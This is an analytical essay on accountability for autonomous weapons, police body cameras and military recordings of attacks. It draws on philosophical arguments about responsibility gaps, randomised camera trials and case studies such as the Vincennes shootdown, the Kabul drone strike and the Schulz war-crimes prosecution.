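
These obstacles are features of current law, and governments could remove some of them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made an argument that no change in the law would answer. He held that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be responsible for what it does, whatever a court might say. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
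2. The more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less its designers control what it does, so the less we can fairly hold them responsible.
3. The same is true of the officer who orders its use. We could insist on blaming the officer anyway, but we would then sometimes be blaming a person for something they had no control over.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible because we cannot punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

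Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the problem. A responsibility gap here means a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that the argument relies on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Heller similarly argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so a person has already decided to kill.

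This is right about the drone that hit the lorry, but it doesn't resolve Sparrow's worry. A machine can be unpredictable without making decisions in any deep sense. If its designers and users could not have foreseen what it would do, they lacked control over the outcome, and it is still hard to see why they should be punished for it.

Other critics reply that soldiers already share responsibility with their superiors. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem. When a private shoots a civilian, the fault often lies with an officer who gave a bad order or a sergeant who neglected the private's training. Replacing the private with a drone doesn't remove the officer or the sergeant, and it adds the technicians who maintained the drone, the officials who bought it and the company that built it.

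People in the chain of command can be punished if they did something wrong, as several did before the lorry strike. If everyone did their job well and the weapon still killed a family, the chain of command offers nobody to punish, but it is unclear that anyone should be punished. When a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and hits a house, most people regard it as a terrible accident and do not conclude that all cruise missiles are immoral. Sparrow's first premise therefore seems too strong, since it would forbid many ordinary weapons.

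A senior officer could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would meet part of Sparrow's objection, because the officer would have agreed to the risk and could have refused it. It would not make the officer guilty of a war crime, because accepting responsibility does not create criminal intent. But the officer would have to explain what happened and could lose command, which is enough for accountability.

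Sparrow's gap therefore exists but probably covers few cases. A more common problem is likely that several people each did something slightly wrong, but none did enough to be convicted.

### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

Another objection, from Heller, is that the law does not punish human soldiers for honest mistakes either. A bomber crew is not guilty of a war crime if an unexpected wind carries its bombs from a base into a village. Neither is a soldier who shoots a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller argues that if people and machines leave the same gap in accountability, the gap cannot be a reason to ban the machines. Critics would have to show that autonomous weapons make unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do.

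Ramos describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. He says it was an honest mistake, and that such a mistake would not be a war crime even if the victims had been civilians. Anyone who assumes that human error leads to a trial is therefore comparing autonomous weapons with a standard that armies have never met.

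Bo replies to Heller that human errors and machine errors cannot be counted separately, because people and software increasingly choose targets together. In the lorry strike, the software mislabelled the pipes and the sergeant accepted the label, and each error depended on the other. Bo also argues that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target, so there is no benchmark to compare the machines against.

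Bo's third objection is that an existing gap should be fixed rather than accepted as the standard. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in an airstrike can feel innocent. The analyst who estimated the casualties felt pressured by the commander, the commander trusted the intelligence, and everyone blames the "mistake" on someone else's part of the process. Bo worries that AI adds more layers to the process and makes it easier to shift blame this way.

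Heller is right that autonomous weapons should be compared with actual soldiers, who are tired, frightened and sometimes prejudiced. But the weapons in that comparison should be ones that exist today. Much of his case rests on the prediction that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than people do. That may well happen, but it cannot justify now using a drone that mistakes pipes for rockets.

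The comparison also has to include more than criminal convictions. Suppose human crews wrongly kill civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and someone faces discipline or worse in eight of those cases, leaving 12 unpunished. Suppose supervised drones wrongly kill civilians in ten of every 1,000 attacks, and someone is punished in one case, leaving nine unpunished. The drones then cause fewer wrongful attacks and fewer unpunished ones, even though a much smaller share is punished. But if the drones are so cheap that the army carries out 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the same rates produce 20 wrongful attacks, 18 of them unpunished. We would need all of these figures to know whether autonomous weapons widen the gap, and Bo is right that we don't have them.

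Human decisions have one clear advantage, which is that the person who made them can account for them. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he could explain which reports he had relied on and why. The sergeant could explain why she didn't press the button, but not why the software chose the lorry. An honest account can help an army avoid similar mistakes, even if nobody is punished.

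### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the company behind it, at the operator's expense.

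A fatal crash involving a supervised self-driving car offers a civilian comparison. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down shortly before the crash. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

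Vasquez and Uber were both at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But the board also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and never correctly identified her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its computer was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, which left Vasquez alone to do monotonous watching, which people do badly.

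So she deserved some blame, but Uber had made several of the decisions that left Herzberg's safety dependent on her, and only she faced a criminal court. Bo cites studies that found a similar pattern in aviation, where people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She fears that courts could blame the operators of AI targeting systems in the same way.

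The sergeant would be easy to blame in this way. She had the button, and the log shows she didn't use it. The major's decision to give her four drones might appear only in a staffing plan that nobody thinks to request, and the engineer's test results are on a company server. A detailed record of the operator's conduct can therefore make misplaced blame more likely if investigators lack an equally good record of what everyone else did.

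Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligence, but a war crime usually requires intent, so the sergeant is less likely to be convicted. She is more likely to suffer a reprimand, a ruined career or public contempt. She also has less freedom than Vasquez had, because a soldier cannot easily refuse a shift she considers unsafe.

Military culture, however, holds commanders responsible for what happens under their command, even when they did not cause it. Uber's executives were under no comparable tradition. A general was among those penalized for Kunduz, and an army that takes the tradition seriously would question the major before it punished the sergeant. Another important difference is who investigates. The safety board was independent of Uber and published its criticisms, so the public could see how much of the fault was the company's, whereas the sergeant's fate would probably depend on officers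 in the same army as the major.

### When someone is liable but nobody prosecutes

Suppose the sergeant did recognise a family in the lorry, disliked the people of that region and let the countdown run. That is a war crime under any reading of the law. There is no responsibility gap, and punishing her would not be scapegoating. But the army's lawyers review the file, call the attack a tragic mistake and close the case.

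A state can narrow a responsibility gap by changing what counts as an offence, or by making itself liable without fault. It can reduce scapegoating by requiring investigators to examine everyone who shaped the attack. When someone is plainly liable and nobody prosecutes, new laws on autonomous weapons would do nothing, because existing law already covers the case. The remedy is a prosecutor who can see the evidence and does not answer to the people under suspicion.

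This may be the most common of the three failures. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. That alone proves little, since such weapons are new and some of the attacks may have been lawful. But she notes that criminal cases over unlawful attacks are rare in general. She attributes this partly to a lack of political will, a widespread belief that some mistakes and civilian deaths are inevitable, and the law's focus on intended harm. The US military punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike on a family in Kabul, which did not involve an autonomous weapon.

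The International Criminal Court can prosecute when national authorities are unwilling or unable to. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members, but the court can still prosecute their soldiers for crimes committed in member states. It depends on governments to arrest suspects and share evidence.

The lorry driver's relatives might be unable to tell an honest mistake from a covered-up murder. In either case, the army would tell them that it regretted the loss of life and that the operator had followed procedure. To find out which it was, someone outside the army would have to see the image on the sergeant's screen and ask her what she saw in it.

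## Did body cameras make police more accountable?

When someone accuses a police officer of using too much force, the investigation often comes down to one person's word against another's. Many people hoped that body cameras, video recorders that officers wear on their uniforms, would change that. In 2014, after a police officer shot Michael Brown dead in Ferguson, Missouri, the Obama administration announced a $75 million programme to put cameras on as many as 50,000 officers. By 2016, nearly half of American police agencies had cameras, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (Seacrest and Snider, 2025), a study for the free-market think tank R Street.

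Supporters expected cameras to deter misconduct, settle disputes about what happened, and help departments discipline officers who broke the rules. A camera can do one of these without the others. Suppose an officer is about to hit a handcuffed man. If he remembers the camera and holds back, it has deterred him. If he hits the man and writes in his report that the man attacked first, the footage can disprove the report. But he will be disciplined only if somebody watches the footage and is willing to punish him.

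Researchers have mostly studied deterrence, by counting uses of force and complaints. A drop in force matters a great deal to the people whom the police would otherwise have hurt, but these counts are little evidence of accountability, because officers could use less force while their department still punished nobody for the force they did use. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), the largest review of the evidence, covered 30 studies and concluded that existing research had not addressed whether cameras strengthen police accountability.

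Lum and colleagues report that the public hoped cameras would restrain officers, while officers came to like them mainly as protection against false complaints. A fall in complaints could therefore please both groups, even though they would explain it differently.

### Rialto and the trials that copied it

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) reports the first randomised trial of police body cameras, which ran for a year from February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Rialto had only 54 frontline officers, too few to compare a group with cameras to a group without, so the researchers randomised 988 shifts instead. Officers wore cameras and told people that they were recording on 489 shifts, and the same officers worked without cameras on the other 499.

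Officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and eight times on shifts with them, according to figures reproduced by Crime in America, a crime news site. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, reports that the difference was statistically significant. But with only 25 incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if cameras made no difference and each incident was equally likely to happen on either kind of shift.

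Complaints fell by about 90% compared with the year before, but did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras. Motherboard's *Researchers release full data from 2012 police body cam study* reports that force also fell on the shifts without cameras. The researchers attributed this to officers getting used to being filmed and staying careful when they were not.

The Rialto study was small but influential. A federal judge cited it in a 2013 ruling against the New York police over stop-and-frisk searches, and it helped persuade other departments to buy cameras.

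Barak Ariel, a criminologist at Cambridge and the Hebrew University who had led the Rialto study, then repeated the design elsewhere with colleagues. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined complaints data from seven sites, including Rialto, covering 1,847 officers and 4,264 shifts. Complaints fell by 93% from the year before the trials, but again did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras.

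*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (2016) found that cameras had no average effect on police use of force across ten trials with 2,122 officers, but that officers were assaulted more often on camera shifts. CrimeSolutions puts the increase in assaults per 1,000 arrests at 14%. Cameras may make some officers hesitate at a dangerous moment, or officers may report more assaults when they know there is footage to support them. Lum and colleagues found an average increase of 16% across 15 studies, but it was not statistically significant, and ten of those studies were Ariel's.

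### The Washington trial

The largest trial was much less encouraging. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the police department in Washington, DC, as it introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016, and reported the results in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. The city hoped that the cameras would increase "accountability for individual interactions", according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, a website by the city's research team, The Lab @ DC. The department randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without them, and the researchers compared the two groups for about seven months.

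Officers with cameras used force an estimated 74 more times per 1,000 officers per year than officers without them, and received 57 more complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from about 97 fewer uses of force to 245 more. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of the city's seven police districts, on arrests for disorderly conduct, or on the outcomes of criminal charges in court.

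Results elsewhere vary widely. In a Las Vegas trial of 416 officers, those with cameras used less force and received fewer complaints, but they also issued more citations and made more arrests, according to the Policing Project's *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* The totals do not record what the people arrested had done, so they cannot be used to judge whether the extra arrests were good. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* page rates an Australian programme as having negative effects on both force and complaints.

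The most favourable large result comes from Brazil, where Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Technology*, found that police used force 61% less often when officers with cameras answered a call. Arrests, handcuffing and other negative interactions fell by 47%. Officers with cameras also filed fewer incomplete reports and recorded 69% more domestic violence. The cameras are unlikely to have caused more domestic violence, so officers had probably been leaving cases out of their reports. The cameras may have helped those victims even if nobody watched the footage.

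Lum and colleagues combined the studies available by September 2019 and found that complaints against police were 17% lower with cameras, though the true average effect was probably between a 1% and a 30% reduction. Police use of force was 7% lower, but the plausible range ran from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase. The researchers could not tell whether complaints fell because officers behaved better or because people became less willing to complain. Someone who shouted at an officer may not want an investigator to watch the video, even if the officer then broke the rules.

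A newer analysis does not change this conclusion much. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Use of force was 11% lower and complaints were 18% lower after the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant. These averages also include training programmes and other reforms, so they do not isolate the effect of cameras.

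### Why the results differ

One reason a study might find no effect is contamination, which happens when a treatment also affects the comparison group. Suppose officers use force on 10 of every 1,000 shifts. They start wearing cameras on alternate shifts, but become more careful on every shift, and now use force on five of every 1,000 shifts of either kind. The cameras have halved the use of force, but a researcher who compares shifts with and without cameras will find no effect.

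Ariel and colleagues think something like this explains the 93% fall in complaints, and call it "contagious accountability". They may be right, but a new police chief, a change in how departments record complaints, or a general decline in complaints would produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to follow similar departments without cameras to tell these explanations apart. "Accountability" is also too strong a word, because officers can become more careful without becoming more accountable.

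Contamination is a less convincing explanation for Washington, where different officers made up the two groups. Officers with and without cameras still responded together to about a third of calls. But if cameras had made everyone more careful, force and complaints should have fallen across the department after they arrived, and Yokum and colleagues found no change in either group.

Another possibility is that cameras work best on officers who want them. Jefferys and colleagues report that force and complaints fell by an average of 31% in two trials where officers volunteered, the Las Vegas trial and an early one in Orlando, Florida. In ten studies where a reform was compulsory, the average fall was 8% and could easily have been due to chance. Both volunteer trials chose at random which volunteers got cameras, so the result is not just due to better officers signing up. But volunteers may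 be more willing to switch their cameras on. A police chief who makes every officer wear a camera should therefore probably not expect the Las Vegas result. Even this is uncertain, because the difference between the voluntary and compulsory studies was not statistically significant.

Jefferys and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the volunteer trials were among the first. Officers who had never worn a camera may have expected their superiors to examine the footage much more closely than they could. If so, the deterrent effect would fade once officers learned that almost nobody watched it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Among the 20 studies whose starting year Lum and colleagues knew, effects on force tended to be weaker in departments that adopted cameras later, but the trend was not statistically significant.

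Departments with serious problems may also have more room to improve. In five departments that had recently faced a federal review or a notorious incident, complaints fell by 38%, compared with 10% elsewhere. That difference, too, could be chance, and changes in the use of force did not clearly differ between the two groups. Small trials also produce extreme results more often than large ones, and a department that halves its use of force gets more attention than one where nothing changes. This may explain some of the gap between Rialto and Washington.

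### Who controls the record button

The finding most directly relevant to policy concerns who decides when to record. In Ariel's ten trials, officers were supposed to switch on the camera as soon as they left the car to deal with someone, tell the person they were recording, and keep recording until the situation was stable or the suspect was in custody. There were a few exceptions, such as meetings with informants. Some departments let officers decide when to record anyway.

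*Increases in Police Use of Force in the Presence of Body-Worn Cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) therefore sorts the sites by how well officers had followed the rules. At three sites where officers followed them, use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. At three sites where officers chose when to record on camera shifts but left the cameras behind on other shifts, use of force was 71% higher on camera shifts. At four sites where officers broke the rules on both kinds of shift, there was no difference.

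If officers normally used force in 100 of every 10,000 arrests, these results would mean 63 uses of force under strict recording and 171 under discretion. Discretion plausibly weakens deterrence, since an officer who can leave the camera off has little to fear from it. It is less clear why force would rise above its normal level. Perhaps officers switched on the camera halfway through an argument, and the other person took it as a provocation.

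The researchers randomised shifts within each site, so the rise at the three discretionary sites comes from a fair comparison between shifts at the same site. The difference between the groups of sites is less certain, because nobody randomly chose which departments would follow the rules. A department that can't get its officers to use cameras properly may have weak supervision in other ways, and that could be what makes cameras backfire. Each group also contained only a few sites.

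The measurements were imperfect as well. Officers reported their own use of force, and an officer who knows that a shove is on video has more reason to report it. Some of the 71% increase might therefore come from more honest reporting. One of the compliance tests was crude, because it counted a camera shift as a breach only if the officer recorded nothing. An officer who filmed one encounter out of ten would have passed.

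A wider review by Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern. Force was 29% lower in studies where officers mostly used the cameras as instructed, and 20% higher in studies where they often did not, although the increase could be due to chance. The review includes Ariel's ten trials, so it does not independently confirm their results. Washington is an important counterexample. Force did not fall there, even though on 98% of days in 2016 officers uploaded an average of at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended.

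Strict recording rules probably help, but they don't guarantee that officers will use less force. There is a stronger case that they improve accountability, because they determine whether there is any evidence to examine. Even a high recording rate can miss much of the unjustified force. Suppose officers record 950 of 1,000 encounters, and 20 of the 1,000 involve unjustified force. If officers leave the camera off when they expect trouble, the 50 unrecorded encounters could include ten of those 20. The department could accurately report that it records 95% of encounters, yet have no footage of half the encounters that involved unjustified force.

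In the early years, officers often forgot to switch on their cameras, as Seacrest and Snider describe, and agencies responded with written rules and penalties. Newer cameras can start automatically when an officer turns on the car's emergency lights or activates a Taser. Many also save footage from shortly before the officer presses the button, which can show how a confrontation began. Automatic recording removes the excuse of forgetting, but an officer who punches someone without using the lights or a Taser may not trigger it.

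### Who watches the footage

Most footage probably goes unwatched because there is far too much of it. In the Washington trial, each officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging just over 11 minutes each. For 1,189 officers, that is roughly 145,000 hours a year, enough to occupy about 80 people full time. A supervisor is likely to look at a recording only after someone has complained, been injured or gone to court.

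Some people do not complain, perhaps because they fear the police, have a criminal record, or assume that nobody will believe them. If a department reviews footage only after complaints, its cameras do little for these people beyond any deterrent effect. Four full-time reviewers could watch a random 5% of Washington's footage, which would give officers some reason to think that an unreported incident might come to light.

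Storage rules can leave reviewers without footage, as when a department deletes routine recordings after 60 days and a man complains after 90. About ten years ago, American states began writing rules for body cameras, and these differ a good deal. Seacrest and Snider report that South Carolina required agencies to set up camera programmes and to meet minimum standards for activation, storage, access and privacy, while Nebraska regulated cameras without requiring them. Many small rural departments have struggled with the cost and work of storing video and making it available.

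Accountability also depends on whether officers watch the footage before writing their reports. Watching first lets an officer correct honest errors of memory, which makes the report more accurate. But a dishonest officer can find out what the camera missed and then describe a threat just outside the frame. If officers have to write an account before watching, investigators can compare it with the footage. Officers could add a second statement afterwards, so little accuracy would be lost.

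### Who decides what the public sees

Police departments usually hold the footage of their own officers. Seacrest and Snider, citing a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, explain that for years inconsistent rules let each agency decide what to publish. Critics accused departments of releasing videos that supported the official story and withholding ones that incriminated officers.

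Police departments sometimes have good reasons not to publish footage. A video may show a rape victim, a child or the inside of someone's home, and early publication can influence witnesses. But these reasons apply about equally to footage that clears an officer and footage that incriminates one. If a department publishes footage that clears officers within a day and withholds footage that incriminates them for a year, privacy probably doesn't explain the difference.

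Selective release can also leave the public worse informed than no release. Suppose a department has ten videos of shootings and publishes only the five that support its officers. Viewers who see only justified shootings will get the wrong idea about the other five. A fixed deadline for releasing every video of a serious incident, with a judge deciding on exceptions, would largely prevent this.

An independent reviewer does not need the video to be public. In Washington, people can complain to the police department or to a separate Office of Police Complaints. An office like this can do its job if it has a right to the footage and does not rely on the department to choose the relevant clips.

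### Does footage change what happens to officers?

If cameras settle disputed accounts, investigators should less often have to leave a complaint unresolved for lack of evidence. Yokum and colleagues tested something close to this by separately counting the complaints that investigators upheld, rejected, and left unresolved for lack of evidence. Cameras had no statistically significant effect on any of these numbers.

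This is some of the most relevant evidence on accountability from any of the trials, and it is disappointing. But it is weaker than the trial's overall size suggests. Splitting complaints into three groups leaves fewer in each, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Officers without cameras may also have been filmed by colleagues who had them, which would make their cases more like those of officers with cameras. The trial also counted how many complaints of each kind officers received, but did not track whether investigators watched the video or how severely the department punished officers.

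Footage can be decisive in individual cases. In April 2017 Roy Oliver, a police officer in Balch Springs, Texas, fired a rifle into a car of teenagers leaving a party and killed Jordan Edwards, who was 15. The police chief first said the car had been reversing aggressively towards the officers, but after watching body-camera video he said it had been driving away. The department fired Oliver, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2018.

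The other boys in the car could have contradicted the first official account, but investigators might have believed the police over them. The video made that account impossible to defend. It led to a conviction because the chief corrected himself, a prosecutor brought charges and a jury was willing to convict. If the chief had kept the footage to himself, the video would have made much less difference.

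Cameras also produce evidence against the people officers arrest, and this may be the more common use. Seacrest and Snider note that video has proved valuable at trial because it can corroborate an officer's testimony and clarify the order of events. It can help convict guilty people and protect officers from false accusations, which are real benefits but not the one that protesters in Ferguson wanted. The Washington trial found no significant effect on prosecutions either, although the researchers could track only the initial arrest charges.

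A city could therefore have good reasons to buy cameras even if no officer were ever disciplined because of them. Fewer complaints mean fewer investigations to pay for, and if the Brazilian results hold elsewhere, fewer people will get hurt. But a city that buys cameras to make its police answer for their conduct also has to decide who will review the footage and what that reviewer can do.

### Letting software watch

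Police departments have begun to use AI to search footage that nobody has time to watch. Companies such as Truleo sell software that processes recordings automatically. Seacrest and Snider write that AI can analyse hundreds of hours of video in seconds. Early pilot programmes suggest that, when people supervise it, AI can find overlooked evidence and possible misconduct.

This could remove the main practical obstacle to routine review. Officers in the Washington trial recorded about 790,000 videos a year. If software flagged the most worrying 1%, one person working full time could watch all of them. The department could find an officer who repeatedly threatens people even if none of them complains. The prospect of such a search might also restore some of the deterrence cameras lose when officers realise nobody watches the footage.

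The quality of the search would depend heavily on what the software looks for. A program that mostly analyses speech might flag an officer who swears and miss one who calmly kneels on someone's back. The reviewer would never see the missed video. Automation bias is also as much a risk here as it is for an analyst approving military targets. A department could check what the software misses by having people watch a random sample of unflagged videos.

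Software that can search every recording for police misconduct is also a danger to the public, because it can search the same recordings for faces at a protest. Seacrest and Snider recommend limiting facial recognition at protests, leaving final decisions to trained people, and having civilian review boards oversee the rules.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI review leads to more discipline. Jefferys and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to study how these tools affect police reform. A department that buys the software usually decides which behaviour it flags, who receives the alerts and whether anyone outside the department can see them. If the alerts go only to an officer's own sergeant, who can dismiss them without giving a reason, the department will know more about its officers' conduct, but the officers will not have to answer to anyone new.

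## What have recordings done for accountability in war?

Armed forces recorded their own attacks long before police officers wore cameras. Fighter planes carried gun cameras in the Second World War, warships store what their radars detect, and drones film the people they attack. Nobody has tested the effect of these recordings the way researchers tested police cameras, so the evidence consists of individual cases. None of the cases below involves an autonomous weapon, but they are still useful. Whether an audit log, a stored record of what a weapon and its operators did, will make autonomous weapons accountable depends on how armies and courts treat it, and they have been receiving such records for decades.

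### Recordings of mistakes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking warplane and shot it down. Hours later Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, repeated the crew's account to reporters, saying that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship at about 450 knots.

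The ship's combat system had recorded radar and transponder data on tape, and the data contradicted the crew's accounts. The airliner had been inside the corridor, climbing steadily at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military's investigation, compared the tapes with the crew's statements and concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted their perceptions. The Pentagon published a censored version of his report that August.

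The tapes corrected the public account within seven weeks, faster than in most of the later cases. But the defence secretary rejected a proposal to censure one officer, and the Navy punished nobody. It later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. The military also chose what to leave out of the published report. The public learned only in 1992, from Newsweek and ABC News, that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

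In the second case, the recording captured what people said. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone, working from a base in Nevada, followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. They suspected the vehicles were carrying Taliban fighters to attack American soldiers nearby, but the passengers were civilians. Helicopters fired on them and killed 15 or 16 people by the American count, or 23 according to local elders.

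General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, apologised within days, so the recording wasn't needed to show that the attack was a mistake. But the transcript of the crew's conversation helped to explain how it happened. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported seeing children. The crew disputed this, and one of them complained that the analysts were quicker to report a child than a rifle. By the time the officer on the ground approved the attack, the children were being described as "adolescents".

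A military investigation blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew, as well as failures at command posts. McChrystal reprimanded or admonished six officers, but nobody faced a court martial. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript under the Freedom of Information Act and published extracts in April 2011, almost 14 months after the attack.

The third case is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was moving bombs for the Islamic State group. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The operators mistook a black bag holding his boss's laptop for explosives.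 The canisters that men loaded into the car's boot probably contained water.

The military had all this footage and still maintained at first that the strike had been "righteous". That changed only after reporters at The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day using video from other cameras around Kabul. A week after they published their findings, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed no militants. Charlie Savage, one of the paper's reporters, then sued for the drone video. He explains in *I am suing CentCom for aerial footage from the botched Aug. 29 drone strike* that the request covered the time from five minutes before the drone began tracking the car until five minutes after the missile hit.

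The lawsuit produced 25 minutes of footage from two drones, which the paper published in January 2022. Blurry figures move around a courtyard as the car backs in, and children walk in the street outside. A Pentagon official acknowledged that at least one child was visible in the blast zone about two minutes before the launch, but said that this was obvious only in hindsight. Viewers can now judge that claim, but they cannot tell from the footage how the operators came to believe that Ahmadi was a bomber, because that happened over the preceding hours and the footage has no sound.

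The Air Force's inspector general had already investigated. He found no violation of the law, blamed confirmation bias, and did not recommend disciplining anyone. The lawsuit won a rare public release of the footage, but by then officials had decided not to punish anyone.

### Killings filmed on helmet cameras

Murder charges followed two other recordings. On 15 September 2011, a patrol of Royal Marines in Helmand, Afghanistan, found an insurgent whom a helicopter had badly wounded. Sergeant Alexander Blackman shot him in the chest with a pistol. Another marine's helmet camera recorded Blackman telling his men that this should not go any further because "I just broke the Geneva Convention."

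The recording stayed private for about a year, until civilian police investigating something else found it on a marine's laptop. Blackman told the court martial that he had thought the man was already dead, but it convicted him of murder in November 2013. The judge let the media publish audio and some still images but not video of the shooting, which he feared extremists would use as propaganda. In 2017 an appeal court heard new psychiatric evidence, reduced the conviction to manslaughter for diminished responsibility, and cut the sentence to seven years. Blackman left prison that April.

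Without the video, there would probably have been no case. The victim was an enemy fighter whom a helicopter crew had already shot, his body was in Helmand, and everyone who saw him die belonged to the patrol. Prosecutors also needed the sound, because silent footage would have shown only a marine shooting a man who might already have been dead. Blackman's words on the recording indicated that he knew he was breaking the law.

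The Australian case began when elders from a village in Uruzgan told the Australian military that its soldiers had unlawfully killed a man named Dad Mohammad in May 2012. According to a report described in Bolza's *Special Air Service Regiment trooper Oliver Jordan Schulz*, military officials were sceptical because elders there had made similar claims before and no villager had seen the shooting. The report said that Mohammad had been "tactically manoeuvring" and had shown hostile intent. Investigators concluded that the killing was lawful.

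A patrol dog handler's helmet camera recorded a soldier shooting a man in Afghanistan, and in March 2020 the Australian broadcaster ABC showed the video on its programme Four Corners. RNZ's *Video captured by Australian soldier in Afghanistan may result in war crimes charges* (2020) compares the video with the account investigators had heard, in which the soldier said he fired in self-defence from 15 to 20 metres away at a man with a radio. The video shows the man lying still on his back for more than 20 seconds with what look like prayer beads in his hand. The soldier, less than two metres away, asks three times whether he should "drop" him and then shoots him three times.

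The defence minister referred the case to the federal police. In March 2023, they charged Oliver Schulz, a former trooper in Australia's Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), with the war crime of murder. Prosecutors allege that someone planted a radio and a mobile phone on the body. Police also rely on messages Schulz sent the next day, including "Got to love hunting season."

Schulz pleaded not guilty in October 2025. Wark's *War crimes trial could be years away for ex-SAS soldier* reports that neither side had seen all the evidence by then, because the government was still deciding what it could release without endangering national security. O'Brien's *Australia's 'Most Decorated' Soldier Charged with Five War Crimes of Murder* (2026) gives the trial date as February 2027. If it starts then, almost 15 years will have passed since the killing, and nearly seven since millions of people could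 watch it on television.

The jury will have to decide what the video proves. Under Australian law, prosecutors must prove that Mohammad was not a combatant or was out of action, and that Schulz knew this or was reckless about it (Rubinsztein-Dunlop, 2025, *Former SAS trooper to be first Australian soldier to face war crime trial*). The video shows where Mohammad was lying but not what Schulz had learned at his briefing or heard from the helicopters, and the commander's answer to Schulz's question is inaudible.

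Accountability also depends on the quality of the other records. AAP's *Questions swirl around SAS Afghan war crime evidence* reports that the military's first assessment of the shooting summarised Schulz's account in bullet points. If investigators had recorded his full statement in 2012, the court could compare it with the video line by line.

Courts also need the original file, because broadcasters edit footage and viewers of any clip have to trust whoever edited it. Taylor's *Independent review into ‘misleading’ ABC war reporting, revealed by Seven’s Spotlight* describes how an ABC video editor added extra gunshots to helmet-camera footage in a different Four Corners story about Australian commandos. The Schulz video was not involved.

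### When officials choose what to show

On 2 September 2025, the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it said was smuggling drugs from Venezuela. President Trump posted a short video of the strike the same day and said that 11 people had died. The clip ends before the most disputed part of the attack, a second strike. In late November, The Washington Post reported that the second strike had killed two men who were clinging to the wreckage after the first. The White House then confirmed the second strike and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it.

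Many lawyers reject the government's claim that it is at war with drug cartels, but even in a war it is a crime to kill shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The full video is therefore central evidence about whether the second strike was a crime. Senior members of Congress watched it behind closed doors in December and disagreed about it. Jim Himes, a Democrat, called it one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the survivors had been trying to right a boat full of drugs and the strike was lawful.

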